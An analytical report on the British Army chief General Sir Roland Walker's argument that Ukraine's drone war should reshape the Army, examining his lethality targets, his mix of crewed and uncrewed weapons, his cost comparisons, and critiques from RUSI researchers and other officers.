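# General Sir Roland Walker on the drone war in Ukraine and its lessons for the British Army

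## Walker, his post and his plan for the British Army

General Sir Roland "Roly" Walker became Chief of the General Staff (CGS), the professional head of the British Army, on 15 June 2024. He argues that the war in Ukraine has shown the value of cheap drones, dense sensor networks and fast targeting, and that the Army should rebuild itself around uncrewed weapons and the software that connects them. According to the government's biography, *General Sir Roly Walker KCB DSO*, he joined the Irish Guards as an officer in 1993, commanded the Grenadier Guards in 2009, and served in Northern Ireland, Iraq and Afghanistan. He also served with UK special forces from 1997, according to the British Army's *Senior leaders* page. From April 2021 he was Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff in charge of strategy and operations, so his job included Britain's military response to Russia's full-scale invasion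 of Ukraine.

A CGS commands the Army's people, plans its future forces and keeps it fit to fight. He can take a concern directly to the Defence Secretary or the Prime Minister. He does not set his own budget, and a reorganisation in April 2025 put more of the decisions about money in other hands. Under the reform, which ministers announced in the UK Parliament's *Defence Reform* (2025), the Chief of the Defence Staff commands the heads of the services for the first time, and a new official, the National Armaments Director, holds the investment budget. The department as a whole then divides its money according to ministers' priorities. Walker can therefore change how the Army trains and organises itself, and a small team in his headquarters, Task Force Rapstone, can buy some equipment quickly. Anything larger needs other people's agreement, which is one reason he makes so many speeches. The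 main ones are these:

- 23 July 2024: Walker (2024), in *‘Pulling the Future into the Present’, RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2024*, announced his targets for the Army. RUSI is the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. The Independent's *Head of the Army vows to improve ‘lethality’ without increasing troop numbers* (2024) called it his first public speech.
- January 2025: at an armoured vehicle conference in Farnborough he argued for keeping strong tank and armoured infantry formations, as the UK Defence Journal's *British forces must retain armoured formations* (2025) reported.
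- 17 June 2025: Walker (2025), in *RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2025*, described the mix of crewed, reusable and disposable weapons he wants.
- January 2026: in the British Army's *International Armoured Vehicle Conference 2026* (2026), the text of another speech to that industry, he asked what the Army would change if it knew it would fight in 2027.
- 23–24 June 2026: Walker (2026), in *Chief of the General Staff*, opened a third RUSI conference with an account of the year's progress.
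- Mid-October 2026: at Catterick Garrison he told about 700 soldiers that the public would have to accept sacrifices for defence.

### The problem he described in 2024

Walker began his July 2024 speech with two complaints about the Army. He said some people in it still had a "big Army" mindset and thought that troop numbers alone decide fighting power, when Britain has a medium-sized army and should plan as one. (A year later, the government's Strategic Defence Review, or SDR, left the Army medium-sized. Forces News reported that it recommended a minimum of 100,000 soldiers, 73,000 of them regulars, with a small increase in regulars to be considered when funding allows.) He also complained that the Army was too slow to turn ideas into training. Its concept writers' ideas about future war shape equipment programmes that take decades, and trainers rewrite the field manuals only when the equipment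 is nearly ready. Walker put the gap between what the Army thinks and what it teaches at up to twenty years. He wanted it nearer twenty weeks, and twenty minutes for urgent changes in combat.

The Army had new vehicles on order, but they would take longer to arrive in large numbers than Walker thought Britain had. If war came first, the Army would fight with "much of the old hardware" and be limited by the stockpiles and supply systems behind it. His later figures support this concern. In January 2026 he expected 18 new Challenger 3 tanks in 2027 and the first of the Army's new mobile howitzers in 2029, according to the British Army text, and he acknowledged delays to the Boxer armoured vehicle.

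He proposed a hybrid force that would keep the old tanks and guns, surround them with cheap sensors and drones, and connect everything with software. He cited Ukraine's army as proof that this mix can work. In *Measuring Lethality*, a RUSI research paper that supports the Army's own work on force design, Reynolds and Watling (2026) recall some scepticism about whether he could do it, because the Army's modernisation was stalling. They add that few people disputed his starting point, that British troops facing Russia would be outnumbered.

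### The targets and the recipe

Walker wanted the Army to double its fighting power within three years and triple it by 2030. He later confirmed that the baseline is 2024, so the deadline for the doubling is 2027. He defines fighting power as a combination of good ideas, the will to fight and the equipment in soldiers' hands. The hybrid force is supposed to deliver the doubling, and the new vehicles the tripling.

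Walker calls the result "fifth-generation land forces", echoing the term for fighter aircraft such as the F-35. He defined them as forces that use artificial intelligence and autonomous systems to combine data from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace so that they can hit the enemy precisely. In practice, this means a network through which any sensor, including an ally's, can pass a target to any weapon. His aim is an "unfair fight", one so lopsided that nobody would choose to start it.

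He also said that any British land force should be able to destroy an enemy at least three times its size, and keep on doing it. He did not specify which side would be attacking, which affects how demanding this standard is. In US Army planning tables, which Reynolds and Watling reproduce, a force in prepared defences can face an enemy three times its strength, and a force attacking such defences needs three times the defender's strength. For a defender, Walker's standard is therefore close to the existing rule of thumb, although destroying an attacker is harder than stopping one. An attacker, however, would have to win with a ninth of the strength the tables call for. Reynolds and Watling warn that very little operational data supports the three-to-one rule. They also report Walker's suggestion that a British brigade in defence should be able to defeat a Russian combined arms army, which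 is much more demanding than three to one because such an army contains several brigades or divisions.

Under his plan for the doubling, the Army would sense twice as far, decide in half the time, and strike at twice the distance with half as many munitions.

### One target, from detection to strike

The recipe is easier to understand with the kill chain in mind, which is soldiers' term for the steps between noticing a target and destroying it. An enemy howitzer might be hidden in a wood ten kilometres behind the front. The attacker detects it when a reconnaissance drone films it moving or an antenna picks up its crew's radio. Somebody then has to identify it, since a decoy can look much like a real gun from the air, and work out exactly where it is. A commander decides whether the gun is worth a weapon, whether friendly troops are too close, and which weapon to use. The attacker then strikes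 and checks whether the gun still works. The crew can drive away at any point, so the longer these steps take, the more likely the attacker is to lose the target.

The commander might choose a first-person-view (FPV) drone for the strike, a small, cheap aircraft with a camera in its nose. The pilot sits some kilometres away, watches the camera's live picture, usually through goggles, and steers the drone into the gun. The British Army uses the term "one-way effector" for a drone or similar weapon that destroys itself when it strikes. The term also covers much bigger machines. Walker said in June 2025 that British-led forces in Estonia had one-way effectors able to hit targets more than 250 kilometres away.

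The howitzer's side can fight back with electronic warfare, which means detecting, jamming or deceiving an enemy's radio, radar and navigation signals, and protecting your own. A jammer near the gun can drown out the link between pilot and drone, so that the pilot loses the picture just before impact. False satellite-navigation signals can send a longer-range weapon into an empty field. The pilot's transmissions may also reveal his position, and the howitzer's side can then run its own kill chain against him.

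Reynolds and Watling use an invented case to show how a drone's results can fall short of its potential. Suppose planners expect an FPV crew to have a 0.2 probability of killing an infantry target, and real crews manage 0.08. The crews are losing 60% of the drone's potential. The cause could be delay between detection and attack, bad weather or jamming. The pilots might be working so close to the front that the enemy finds them, or so far back that their drones reach the target area with too little range left. A better drone would solve only some of these problems.

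### What would count as double?

Walker did not say how to combine his four ratios into one number, and the result depends heavily on the method. Multiplying four twofold improvements gives a sixteenfold improvement, while averaging them gives a twofold one. The ratios also measure different kinds of improvement. Halving the munitions needed per target would, by itself, double the number of targets that a fixed stockpile can destroy, but seeing twice as far helps destroy more targets only if weapons can reach what the sensors find.

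Reynolds and Watling think any single score for lethality is dangerous, because it hides how the parts depend on each other. Their example is a tank upgrade that adds armour and firepower, and therefore weight, while somebody saves money by leaving out the stronger engine. On paper the tank is now more lethal. In the field it is unusable. They would track four things separately:

- overmatch, the share of British weapons and vehicles that can beat or seriously threaten the enemy systems they are meant to face;
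- potential, the most damage a unit could do in one action;
- endurance, how long a force can keep doing damage before it is spent;
- efficiency, the damage done for the money.

In Reynolds and Watling's example, an Apache helicopter carries eight missiles, each with a 0.75 chance of a kill, a figure they chose arbitrarily. Its potential is therefore six targets per sortie, but whether it gets six depends on the crew. Reynolds and Watling do not calculate any of the four for the British Army, because the data is not public.

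Ministers have not said how to measure progress either. In *Army*, a written answer to Parliament, Pollard (2024), a defence minister, said that ministers were "fully supportive" of the doubling and tripling. A month later, an MP asked whether buying a particular missile would count towards the target. Pollard (2025), in *Army*, replied that the ambition was "a principle to guide Army modernisation" and was not tied to specific programmes. Outsiders therefore had nothing to check Walker's statement against when he told RUSI in June 2025 that he believed the Army was on track "for now" to double by 2027. He acknowledged that not all soldiers were experiencing the change yet.

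### Tenfold by 2035

The SDR, published in June 2025, urged the Army to be "bolder in its ambition, seeking to increase lethality 10-fold", as quoted by Janes. It tied this to "recce-strike", the Army's name for linking reconnaissance and weapons closely enough to hit a target within minutes of seeing it. The government's announcement, *British Army to increase lethality over the next decade*, gave the Army ten years. Walker welcomed the target and now gives the deadline as 2035.

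Walker has given 2024 as the starting point only for his own two targets. If the third also starts from 2024, fighting power would have to grow by about 26% a year until 2027, 14% a year from 2027 to 2030 and 27% a year from 2030 to 2035. The fastest growth would come last, after the new vehicles that were meant to triple fighting power.

The measure is also unclear. The SDR target is for lethality, which Walker defines as the ability to project destructive force while staying protected and able to keep going. Yet he describes the SDR's tenfold aim as one for fighting power, his original measure, which also includes ideas and morale. Reynolds and Watling define lethality as the rate at which a force inflicts damage relative to the rate at which it takes casualties. They note that the SDR also recommended working out how to measure lethality, which left people asking where the tenfold figure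 came from. When an MP asked for the metric, Eagle (2025), in *Defence*, pointed to internal models and classified simulations. The only public sign of progress she cited on striking targets was a shorter time between sensing a target and shooting at it, which is only part of lethality.

Even people close to the subject have confused the targets. In *Speech at DSEI by Deputy Chief of the General Staff*, Walker's deputy gave 2030 as the date for the doubling. *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action*, a commentary from his usual hosts, RUSI, said he would double by 2027 and double again by 2030, which would make four times rather than three.

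### The 2027 question

By January 2026 Walker had moved from talking about multiples to talking about a date. He asked what the Army would be doing differently if it knew it would be in large-scale combat in 2027, and why it wasn't doing that already. He calls this a "pre-mortem", an exercise in which planners imagine a bad outcome and work backwards from it. It is not a forecast, and in 2024 he had repeated the then Chief of the Defence Staff's reassurance that Britain was not on an inexorable path to war.

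According to the British Army text, the exercise produced five priorities. The Army should put NATO's war plans and Britain's own defence first, and design its forces to fit them. The Allied Rapid Reaction Corps, the British-led NATO headquarters that commands the Army's two fighting divisions, must be ready for the tasks NATO has given it. The Army must move quickly towards the new mix of weapons, above all reusable uncrewed ones. The other two priorities concern Task Force Rapstone, which Walker wants to enlarge and fund with hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

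Some of this was within Walker's power, though the funding was not. In June 2026 he reported that the Army had replaced its Field Army headquarters with a single Army Headquarters. He also told units that could not find themselves in NATO's plans to question why they were doing their current work.

That was the background to his remarks at Catterick. Forces News published its first report of them, Forces News' *Britons must prepare to make sacrifices for war*, on 15 October 2026. Walker told soldiers of the 1st (UK) Division that politicians were going to try to explain to citizens that they had "got to consent to sacrifices to prioritise defence and security". The public would also have to play a part in the country's defence and back the soldiers who did the fighting. (In the same speech, as Forces News' *Troops must be the best at killing their enemy at short distances* reported on 19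 October, he warned them to prepare for combat at under 40 metres.)

The Defence Secretary, Wes Streeting, said he "fully endorsed" Walker's speech, according to Forces News' *Defence Secretary backs Army chief's 'powerful' nation must make sacrifices speech* of 22 October, even though a serving general who calls for public sacrifice is close to telling ministers how to spend. Britain was then spending 2.6% of GDP on defence, and the government had pledged 3% by the next Parliament. An Ipsos poll that Forces News cited alongside the speech suggests that the conversation about sacrifice will be hard. More than half of the public supported higher defence spending. Of those, 37% wanted the money to come from other government budgets and 36% from general taxation. Half of Britons said they would be unwilling to fight.

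## What Walker says the war shows, and what observers report

Walker gave his fullest account of the war in January 2026, when he spoke to the armoured vehicle industry. According to the British Army text, he made five main claims about the fighting:

- Accurate weapons have become cheap and easy to get, and armies are using them alongside sheer numbers.
- A handful of soldiers with the right technology can hold several kilometres of front. Eighty years ago that would have taken thousands.
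- Ukrainian soldiers are sinking ships they cannot see and keeping enemy aircraft beyond the horizon.
- The Ukrainians have a steady "kill ratio" of about 7 to 1, which rises several times over when they concentrate on a particular objective.
- Along a front of about 1,000 km, and to a depth of 400 km, either side can hit whatever it sees within minutes.

The claim about ships and aircraft dates from Walker's first RUSI speech, *Pulling the Future into the Present* (2024). In June 2026 he told the same conference that the war had "absolutely validated" the Army's analysis of how land warfare is changing.

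### What the front looks like

The first of the five is the best supported. Small drones now cause around 80% of all battlefield casualties, according to the Kyiv Independent (2026). Army Technology (2025) reported "up to 80%" and described this as a vast change from 2022–2024, when artillery and other conventional weapons caused most of the deaths. Both figures are shares, so they would also rise if artillery fired less, and they don't show how many drones it takes to cause one casualty. Even so, a share of roughly 80% suggests that drones are central to the fighting.

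Accounts from the front also support the claim about sensors, at least close to the line. In an interview cited in bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine's war of drones reaches a new level* (2025), Ukraine's 110th Separate Mechanized Brigade described trenches disappearing and a wide "death zone" replacing the front line. The Russians had cut their assault groups to a handful of men because drone crews easily spotted and destroyed larger groups.

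Bad weather can make drones much less effective. During the fighting for the city of Pokrovsk in autumn 2025, a senior Ukrainian officer said that 30 to 40 Russians could slip in when rain or fog hampered Ukrainian drones, compared with no more than 10 otherwise. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk*, which reported his estimate, treated the weather as a contributing but not decisive cause of the Russian gains. Soldiers on both sides can generally hit what they see, but a threefold or fourfold difference suggests that bad weather greatly limits what they see.

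The depth of 400 km is harder to believe. A propeller drone flying at 200 km/h needs two hours to cover that distance, or one hour if Walker meant 200 km on each side of the line. Ballistic missiles are fast enough, but they are neither cheap nor plentiful. His "minutes" are much more plausible for the belt near the front, where pilots already have drones in the air, than for the whole area.

Nobody can check Walker's 7 to 1 ratio as he gave it, because he cited no source and did not say whether he was counting soldiers, vehicles or both. He also did not separate losses in attack from losses in defence, although a force defending prepared positions would normally expect to lose fewer people than its attacker. In the same speech, he noted that Russia fights on despite "absolutely staggering losses".

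The claim about ships needs a smaller correction. The missiles that sank the Russian cruiser Moskva in April 2022 belonged to Ukraine's navy, so the sinking wasn't strictly the army's achievement. It does show what a country can do to a fleet from its own shore, which is how Walker put it in 2024.

### Why a winning tactic stops working

In July 2024 Walker argued that a good tactic may win the first encounter, but that on a battlefield full of sensors the enemy fully understands it by the end of the second and defeats it in the third. In January 2026 he said the same of the Russians, who "adapt and learn incredibly quickly" and have a countermeasure ready by the third encounter. This is why his targets for turning ideas into training are twenty weeks, and twenty minutes in combat. If a tactic lasts for only two fights, a field manual that takes years to write will describe tactics the enemy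 has already beaten.

His remedy is "techcraft", a word he borrowed in 2024 for fieldcraft (a soldier's skill at moving, hiding and observing) combined with technical knowledge. He wants commanders to understand how their weapons work as well as how to use them, and scientists and engineers to work inside command posts, adapting equipment as the fighting changes.

By June 2026 Walker had added a rule that he attributed to the Ukrainians, "problem; payloads; platform". He explained that planners start with the military problem, work out what effect would exploit the enemy's weakness, and only then choose the machine to deliver it. The KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations to Advance* (2025) provides a good example in Ukraine's use of naval drones armed with air-to-air missiles to attack fighter jets. The problem was the jets, the payload was a missile, and the platform was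 a boat. Planners who started by asking what a naval drone is for would probably not have thought of this.

RUSI researchers had reached a similar view before Walker took up his post. Their paper *Mass Precision Strike*, published in April 2024, called the airframe the "least important component" of a drone system and recommended that armies buy subsystems separately instead of complete packages. Buying them separately makes it easier to replace the part that the enemy has learned to defeat.

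Very often that part is the radio link between an FPV drone and its pilot. When a defender jams it, the pilot's side can change frequency, and the defender can then jam the new one. A fibre-optic cable that unwinds from a spool during the flight can replace the radio link, leaving the enemy no signal to jam and no transmission from the pilot to trace. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, and the weight of the spool reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry.

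Another answer to jamming is machine vision, software on the drone that recognises an object in the camera picture and tracks it. If jamming breaks the link near the target, the drone may still be able to finish the attack. Noah Sylvia, in RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, reports that Ukrainian systems frequently use machine vision this way, and that some use simple AI models to navigate where satellite signals are unavailable. They rarely do more than these narrow tasks. The defender has to use physical obstacles and weapons against a drone that no longer needs a radio. Army Technology described nets along the main supply routes.

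Each turn of this cycle makes some existing drones less useful, including those in storage. General Sir Richard Barrons, a retired officer and one of the three external reviewers who wrote the SDR, warned MPs in June 2025 against filling a warehouse with disposable drones that would steadily go out of date, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). He wanted Britain to be able to make drones when it needs them and to update their electronic warfare features quickly enough to keep pace with the war.

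Walker has said little about electronic warfare. He did not mention it in his July 2024 speech or in January 2026, though drones and other uncrewed systems were central both times. In June 2026 he mentioned it twice, briefly, saying that the Army must be able to manoeuvre in the electromagnetic spectrum and that it had received fifty new electronic warfare systems that had proved effective in Ukraine. His theory of the third encounter depends on jamming more than on almost anything else, so he has left out its main example.

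Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at RUSI, says that knowledge of electronic warfare still has not spread widely enough through the British force. He also doubts that the Army has the training areas to practise it at scale, as Forces News' *Drones are unlikely to reduce the need for military personnel* reported in November 2026.

### The limits of adapting quickly

In RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*, Tollast also examines a case in which quick adaptation was not enough. In late 2022 Russia adopted the Geran-2, a cheap, propeller-driven long-range attack drone. Tollast writes that Ukraine responded by using racing-drone technology to build small interceptors, which cost a fraction as much as the cheapest air defence missile. Ukraine recorded its first kill with one in May 2025, seven months, or about thirty weeks, after the test of a model called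 the Sting. Walker's twenty weeks would therefore be fast even for Ukraine, which is fighting for its survival.

By that September, interceptors had brought down 150 of the 800 drones in a single Russian salvo that included decoys and radio relays. The Russians were also changing the Geran-2, adding new warheads, some armour, greater resistance to jamming and rear-facing cameras to help it avoid interceptors. Up to this point, events closely follow Walker's pattern.

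Then Russia began sending large numbers of jet-powered drones, which the interceptors are unlikely to catch. Analysts at Ukraine's Centre for Defence Reforms had warned of this in early 2025, but nobody heeded them, and most of the effort went into improving defences against propeller-driven drones. Tollast argues that the jet drones came from years of industrial strategy, not a quick reaction to the interceptors.

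He does not think Ukraine's method has failed. He and Walker agree that most NATO armies take so long to test and approve modified equipment that the battlefield changes in the meantime. But Walker's account of the three encounters assumes an enemy who responds to your last move, whereas Russia was also preparing a move that had little to do with the last one. So an army that can retune a radio in twenty minutes still needs engineers who started work on a faster interceptor several years ago.

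Russia has also changed how it organises its drone forces. In RUSI's *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine's drone warriors* (2025), Tollast said Ukraine's small, semi-autonomous units were very effective while Russia had no advanced drone operation of its own. He thought Kyiv needed a clear, centralised plan now that it faced Rubikon, a highly organised Russian unit. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) reports that Russia plans drone battalions for its divisions and brigades, and units of attack boats in every fleet. This complicates one of the lessons Walker stresses most, that soldiers at the front should drive the changes. They may be the first to discover what works, but someone above them has to spread it across an army, which Russia seems to be getting good at.

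### How many people a drone needs

In January 2026, Walker concluded from the thinly held front that the conversation was about a smarter and more lethal army, not a bigger one "per se". RUSI's *Integrating Tactical UAVs into the Infantry Battalion*, which Tollast and Jack Watling, co-author of the lethality paper, published in November 2026, is the most direct test of this. They drew on interviews with Ukrainian commanders and data from the war, Forces News reported, and considered how a typical British light infantry battalion of 561 people could carry out its own drone reconnaissance, strikes, interception and resupply.

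They found that drones help a battalion see, strike, survive and manoeuvre, but do not reduce the number of people it needs. Tollast told Forces News that there are star pilots who have killed 300 Russian soldiers, but that they work with radio specialists who know which antennas to use, others who understand cover and concealment, and soldiers who dig the team's positions. The drones also need maintenance, supplies and protection.

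A battalion of fixed size has to find these people among its existing soldiers. If a hypothetical 60 of its 561 soldiers moved to drone teams, roughly one in nine would have left another job. Watling and Tollast would shift some of the battalion's reconnaissance capacity to drones while preserving the skills of snipers and scouts. They would keep the mortars and anti-tank missiles and add teams dedicated to bringing down enemy drones. They want drone operators to remain competent infantry soldiers, and skill in digging and explosives to be spread across the force.

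Walker and the RUSI researchers are partly counting different things. He counts the soldiers who hold a stretch of front, while they count everyone who makes it possible for so few to hold it. Both can be right, but a government has to pay for everyone in the second count. The Ukrainian front is therefore poor evidence that technology can make up for a shortage of soldiers, though a minister looking for savings might take "smarter, not bigger" to mean that it can.

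Walker has not asked for a smaller army. His "smarter" army is the one that would fight first. In June 2026 he described planning for a "second army", based mainly on former soldiers whom Britain could recall to defend the homeland, and speculated about a third for a long war.

Walker and RUSI also differ somewhat on who should fly drones. Walker said in June 2026 that "everyone's got to be able to use" the Army's small drones. In 2024, RUSI had recommended that most types go to specialist formations, though some could go to ordinary units. It reasoned that planning a successful flight requires surveys of radio activity, weather data, intelligence on enemy air defences and knowledge of where other drones are flying. Walker's rule makes more sense for the small drones a section uses to scout nearby ground than for larger ones.

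Training may delay either approach. Soldiers need to practise shooting at drones that can come from any direction, and Tollast asks how they can do that on a firing range without endangering each other.

### Fighting at forty metres

Walker's most recent lesson concerns close-quarters fighting. At Catterick in October 2026 he said that the Army had spent decades perfecting a close battle fought from about 400 metres to about four kilometres in front of its soldiers. He had learned from Ukraine that they must also survive at distances from zero to 40 metres, in tunnels, ruined buildings, thick woods and village streets, Forces News reported. He had already told RUSI in June that soldiers had to be "brilliant at the 40-metre shoot".

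In that June speech he also said he wanted the Army to aim more of its firepower at targets 40 to 400 km away, which used to be the job of air forces. So he thinks the war has extended the land battle in both directions.

The fighting at Pokrovsk suggests how soldiers still meet at such short range when drones are watching the approaches. Men in very small groups, or in fog, get past the drones and through the many gaps in a line held by a handful of soldiers, and then somebody has to find them and clear them out. Watling and Tollast also conclude that infantry remain decisive for taking and holding ground. The Ukrainians have since improved at countering infiltration, and the Kyiv Independent reports that Russian advances largely stalled in 2026.

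### Would NATO fight this way?

Besides warning MPs about obsolete stock in June 2025, Barrons told them that British and NATO forces "would not fight a war like Ukraine has to fight war". He compared drones to the tank and the roadside bomb, each of which set off a long contest with the weapons designed to defeat it. He expected counter-drone technology to "reset the balance", and said drones would remain vital but were not a complete solution.

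Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles* reported a related argument by Justin Bronk, a researcher at RUSI, against the officers, politicians and journalists who think drones have made earlier military doctrine obsolete. RUSI warns, as quoted by Unmanned Airspace, that relying heavily on drones plays to Russia's strengths, because Russian forces have "the most formidable" counter-drone capabilities in the world. They have jammers, adapted infantry weapons and short-range air defences at every level of their ground forces. A NATO army that gave up its artillery and missiles for drones would be relying on the weapons Russia is best prepared to counter.

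How far this counts against Walker depends on whether NATO's other strengths would be available when a war began. Barrons told the same committee that a mobilised NATO "massively over-faces Russia", but that an unmobilised alliance with less American support might be more vulnerable. Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the Chief of the Defence Staff and Walker's superior, said in September 2025 that Britain had been able to rely on air supremacy and safe supply lines in its recent wars, but now had to prepare for a different kind of conflict. British troops in Estonia could therefore spend the first days or weeks of a war fighting rather more like Ukrainians than Barrons's rule suggests.

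Knighton (2025), in *Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton speech at DSEI*, was blunter about what technology had achieved. He said the war was often "more reminiscent of the First World War trenches than the 21st Century" and that its incredible technological advances had "not proved decisive for either side". He drew a lesson close to Walker's own, about how a nation mobilises and adapts.

Tollast's view that drones can give defenders a "decisive advantage" by making the battlefield transparent helps to explain the deadlock. If defenders on both sides have that advantage, neither side's attacks get very far. This is encouraging for an army whose most likely task is to stop a Russian advance into Estonia. It offers less support for Walker's hope in June 2026 that a British-led corps could wear down the enemy's front and then "strike deep to turn a flank".

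Even so, Barrons does not oppose the programme. According to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he told MPs in July 2026 that he would have moved faster on the network linking sensors to weapons and spent more on attritable drones, which are reusable but which an army can accept losing.

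## Crewed and uncrewed weapons: the cost argument and the purchases so far

In his second speech to RUSI, in June 2025, Walker set out a scheme that included the attritable drones Barrons wanted more of. He said that nearly all the Army's lethality came from sophisticated crewed machines such as tanks, attack helicopters and self-propelled howitzers, and that nearly all its equipment budget went on maintaining them or buying new ones. These machines take months to build, and their crews need years of training. If the Army had only these machines to fight with on land, Walker said, "I reckon we lose", however clever the network connecting them.

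Walker's main evidence was that an enemy could take out a £20 million tank and its four experienced crew with a £1,000 drone, flown by someone with a few days' training who is probably nowhere near the tank. He called this the wrong side of the cost curve, because the enemy pays far less to destroy the tank than Britain pays to replace it.

He did not conclude that the Army should give up tanks. Soldiers still have to seize and hold ground, and he thought it made no more sense to send them there in vehicles without guns and armour than on foot without rifles and helmets. He proposed to surround the crewed machines with two kinds of uncrewed ones, which makes three layers:

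- The survivable layer consists of crewed tanks, other fighting vehicles and attack helicopters, which have to protect the people inside them.
- The attritable layer consists of reusable uncrewed machines that fly, float or drive. They carry sensors and launch weapons, and losing one is "not a tragedy".
- The consumable layer consists of cheaper weapons that work once, such as one-way effectors.

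Walker wants 20% of the Army's lethality to come from the survivable layer and 40% from each of the other two layers. He would spend half the money on the survivable layer and half on the other two combined. In June 2026 he said that he meant half of each year's capital spending, and that the shift had to be "unmistakable" by 2030.

### The arithmetic of the mix

Suppose the Army has £100 to spend and wants 100 units of lethality. Under Walker's split, £50 buys 20 units from crewed machines and the other £50 buys 80 from uncrewed ones. Each pound spent on uncrewed weapons therefore has to buy four times as much lethality as a pound spent on crewed ones.

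The mix also implies that the Army's total lethality will grow fivefold if the crewed force's contribution stays the same. Walker said he did not want to cut the crewed machines to a fifth of their planned number, but wanted each one to be "five times more lethal, survivable and sustainable". If today's crewed force produces 20 units of lethality, nearly all the Army has, and stays the same size and still produces 20, those units will make up 20% of the total only when the total reaches 100, five times today's level. His "five times" therefore makes sense if it includes the drones around each tank. Nobody has promised the 25-fold increase that would follow if each tank became five times more lethal on its own and the crewed layer still supplied only a fifth of the total.

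A fivefold increase is more than the tripling Walker wants by 2030 but only half of the SDR's tenfold target. If crewed machines still provided 20% of the Army's lethality at ten times today's level, drones alone could not meet the target, because the crewed machines would have to be twice as lethal as the whole Army is today.

The money is harder. If the equipment budget stayed the same, moving half of it would leave the crewed force to maintain its output on half its present funding. Every pound in the new layers would also have to buy eight times what an average pound buys now. A growing budget eases both problems. (These sums treat lethality as something one can add up across a tank and a drone, which Reynolds and Watling would not accept.)

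### What the prices leave out

Many drones miss, break or lose their signal to jamming, so destroying a tank costs more than the price of one drone. If 90% of drones failed, a figure invented for illustration, the attacker would spend £10,000 on drones for each hit. If destroying the tank took ten hits, the drones would cost £100,000, still only a two-hundredth of the price of the tank.

Walker's £1,000 figure also excludes the cost of operators, their support staff and training. By June 2025 the Army had trained more than 3,000 drone pilots, expected to train another 6,000 within a year and had supplied 200 simulators. Britain can also pay much more for the drones. In September 2026 the Ministry of Defence's *New 'spy' drones to give Army greater powers on the battlefield* (2026) announced a £16 million deal for just over 1,025 small drones, or about £15,600 each. The comparison is rough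 because these are surveillance and training models, many with better cameras than a one-way drone needs. Even at that price and with the same failure rate, a hit would cost about £156,000, less than 1% of the price of a tank.

The comparison is a sound warning that tanks are exposed, but a much weaker guide to what to buy, because it compares the price of a tank with the price of destroying one. A rifle bullet costs far less than the soldier it kills, yet armies still employ soldiers. To show that drones are the better purchase, Walker needs to compare two ways of doing the same job.

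In Walker's example, two attack helicopters can make 16 kills from 16 km away with the weapons they carry. Buying two more would raise that to 32 kills from the same distance. For the price of the extra pair, he said, the Army could instead support the original two with "mule" drones and one-way effectors, and get over 200 kills from more than 50 km.

If the 200 includes the original pair's 16, the same money buys either 16 extra kills or about 184, a ratio of between 11 and 12 to one. But Walker seems to count every weapon carried as a target destroyed. At the illustrative failure rate of 90%, the 184 kills fall to 18, hardly more than the 16 from the extra helicopters if all their missiles hit. This is a harsh test, because real missiles also miss, but it shows how much the helicopter example depends on hit rates. The tank comparison starts from a ratio of 20,000 to one, so it holds under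 almost any assumption about misses.

The longer range keeps the aircrew further from danger, but a propeller drone flying at 200 km/h needs 15 minutes to cover 50 km, and the target may have moved by then. Walker called the example a hypothesis and said he wanted to test it with a prototype on Exercise Steadfast Defender in 2027.

### Whether the Army still needs tanks

Walker has defended armour as firmly as he has criticised the Army's dependence on it. Five months before the RUSI speech, he told the armoured vehicle industry that an army with no armour is "not in the business of fighting and winning" when the fighting is at its worst, as Forces News' *Battlefield is utterly terrifying and we still need tanks* reported. He also pointed to NATO's plans, which require the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps to be able to retake ground the enemy has occupied. "For that reason alone, we must retain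 armoured formations," he said, according to the UK Defence Journal (2025), though he added that they might not look as they once did.

When he returned to the same conference in January 2026, he argued that most soldiers would usually drive into battle and fight from their vehicles, and that in a European war they would meet enemy armour in huge numbers. According to the British Army text, he worried that the Army might fail to field the crewed 20% at all. He acknowledged an investigation into the Ajax reconnaissance vehicle after events on Exercise Titan Storm, and said the Army knew what had to change before soldiers could have confidence in the vehicle.

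Other officers wanted more emphasis on older skills. Lieutenant General Mike Elviss, then commander of the Field Army, said traditional warfare was still a key part of battle despite some people's preoccupation with drones and electronic warfare, according to Shephard's *Lessons from Ukraine are complex, say forces' leaders*. Another speaker at the same event called drones a "shiny object" that distracted armies from conventional fighting.

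A Ukrainian raid near Kupiansk supports the case for the tank. Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a retired colonel, described it in *The tank is not dead* (October 2026), where he argued that Challenger 3 will be a potent weapon if the Army uses it intelligently. A Ukrainian tank and a Bradley fighting vehicle, both with extra protection against drones, attacked a Russian position at Vilkhuvatka. One vehicle fired to keep the Russians under cover while the other moved, and Ukrainian reconnaissance, FPV and bomber drones supported them. Russian drones attacked the vehicles several times on the way out, but both returned undamaged.

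One successful raid cannot show how often such raids fail or settle how much of the budget tanks should get. De Bretton-Gordon acknowledges that the Russians have lost thousands of tanks and that extra armour alone will not save a tank from every drone. His example looks a lot like Walker's scheme, with two crewed vehicles inside a group of reusable and disposable drones. Few people in this debate want to abolish the tank or send it out alone. They disagree more about its share of the budget.

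### Estonia without the tanks

Britain plans to remove its tanks from Estonia, where it is most likely to meet a Russian attack. Under an agreement signed in Tallinn in July 2026, a Mobile Anti-Armour Force is due to replace the armoured battlegroup there in April 2027. The present force relies on Challenger 2 tanks and Warrior infantry fighting vehicles, and the new one will have highly mobile vehicles, advanced weapons and drones, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK replacing tanks deployed in Estonia with drones*. The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *United Kingdom to Increase Military Presence in Estonia* confirmed that the new force will remain at Tapa under Estonia's 1st Infantry Brigade.

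Dan Jarvis, then Defence Secretary, said in Tallinn that a more mobile force "would have a greater effect against Russia than traditional armour" (Gerdžiūnas, 2026, *UK swaps tanks for drones in the Baltics*). The troops will spread out more, which should make them harder to find and hit. A brigade will stay on standby in Britain to reinforce them.

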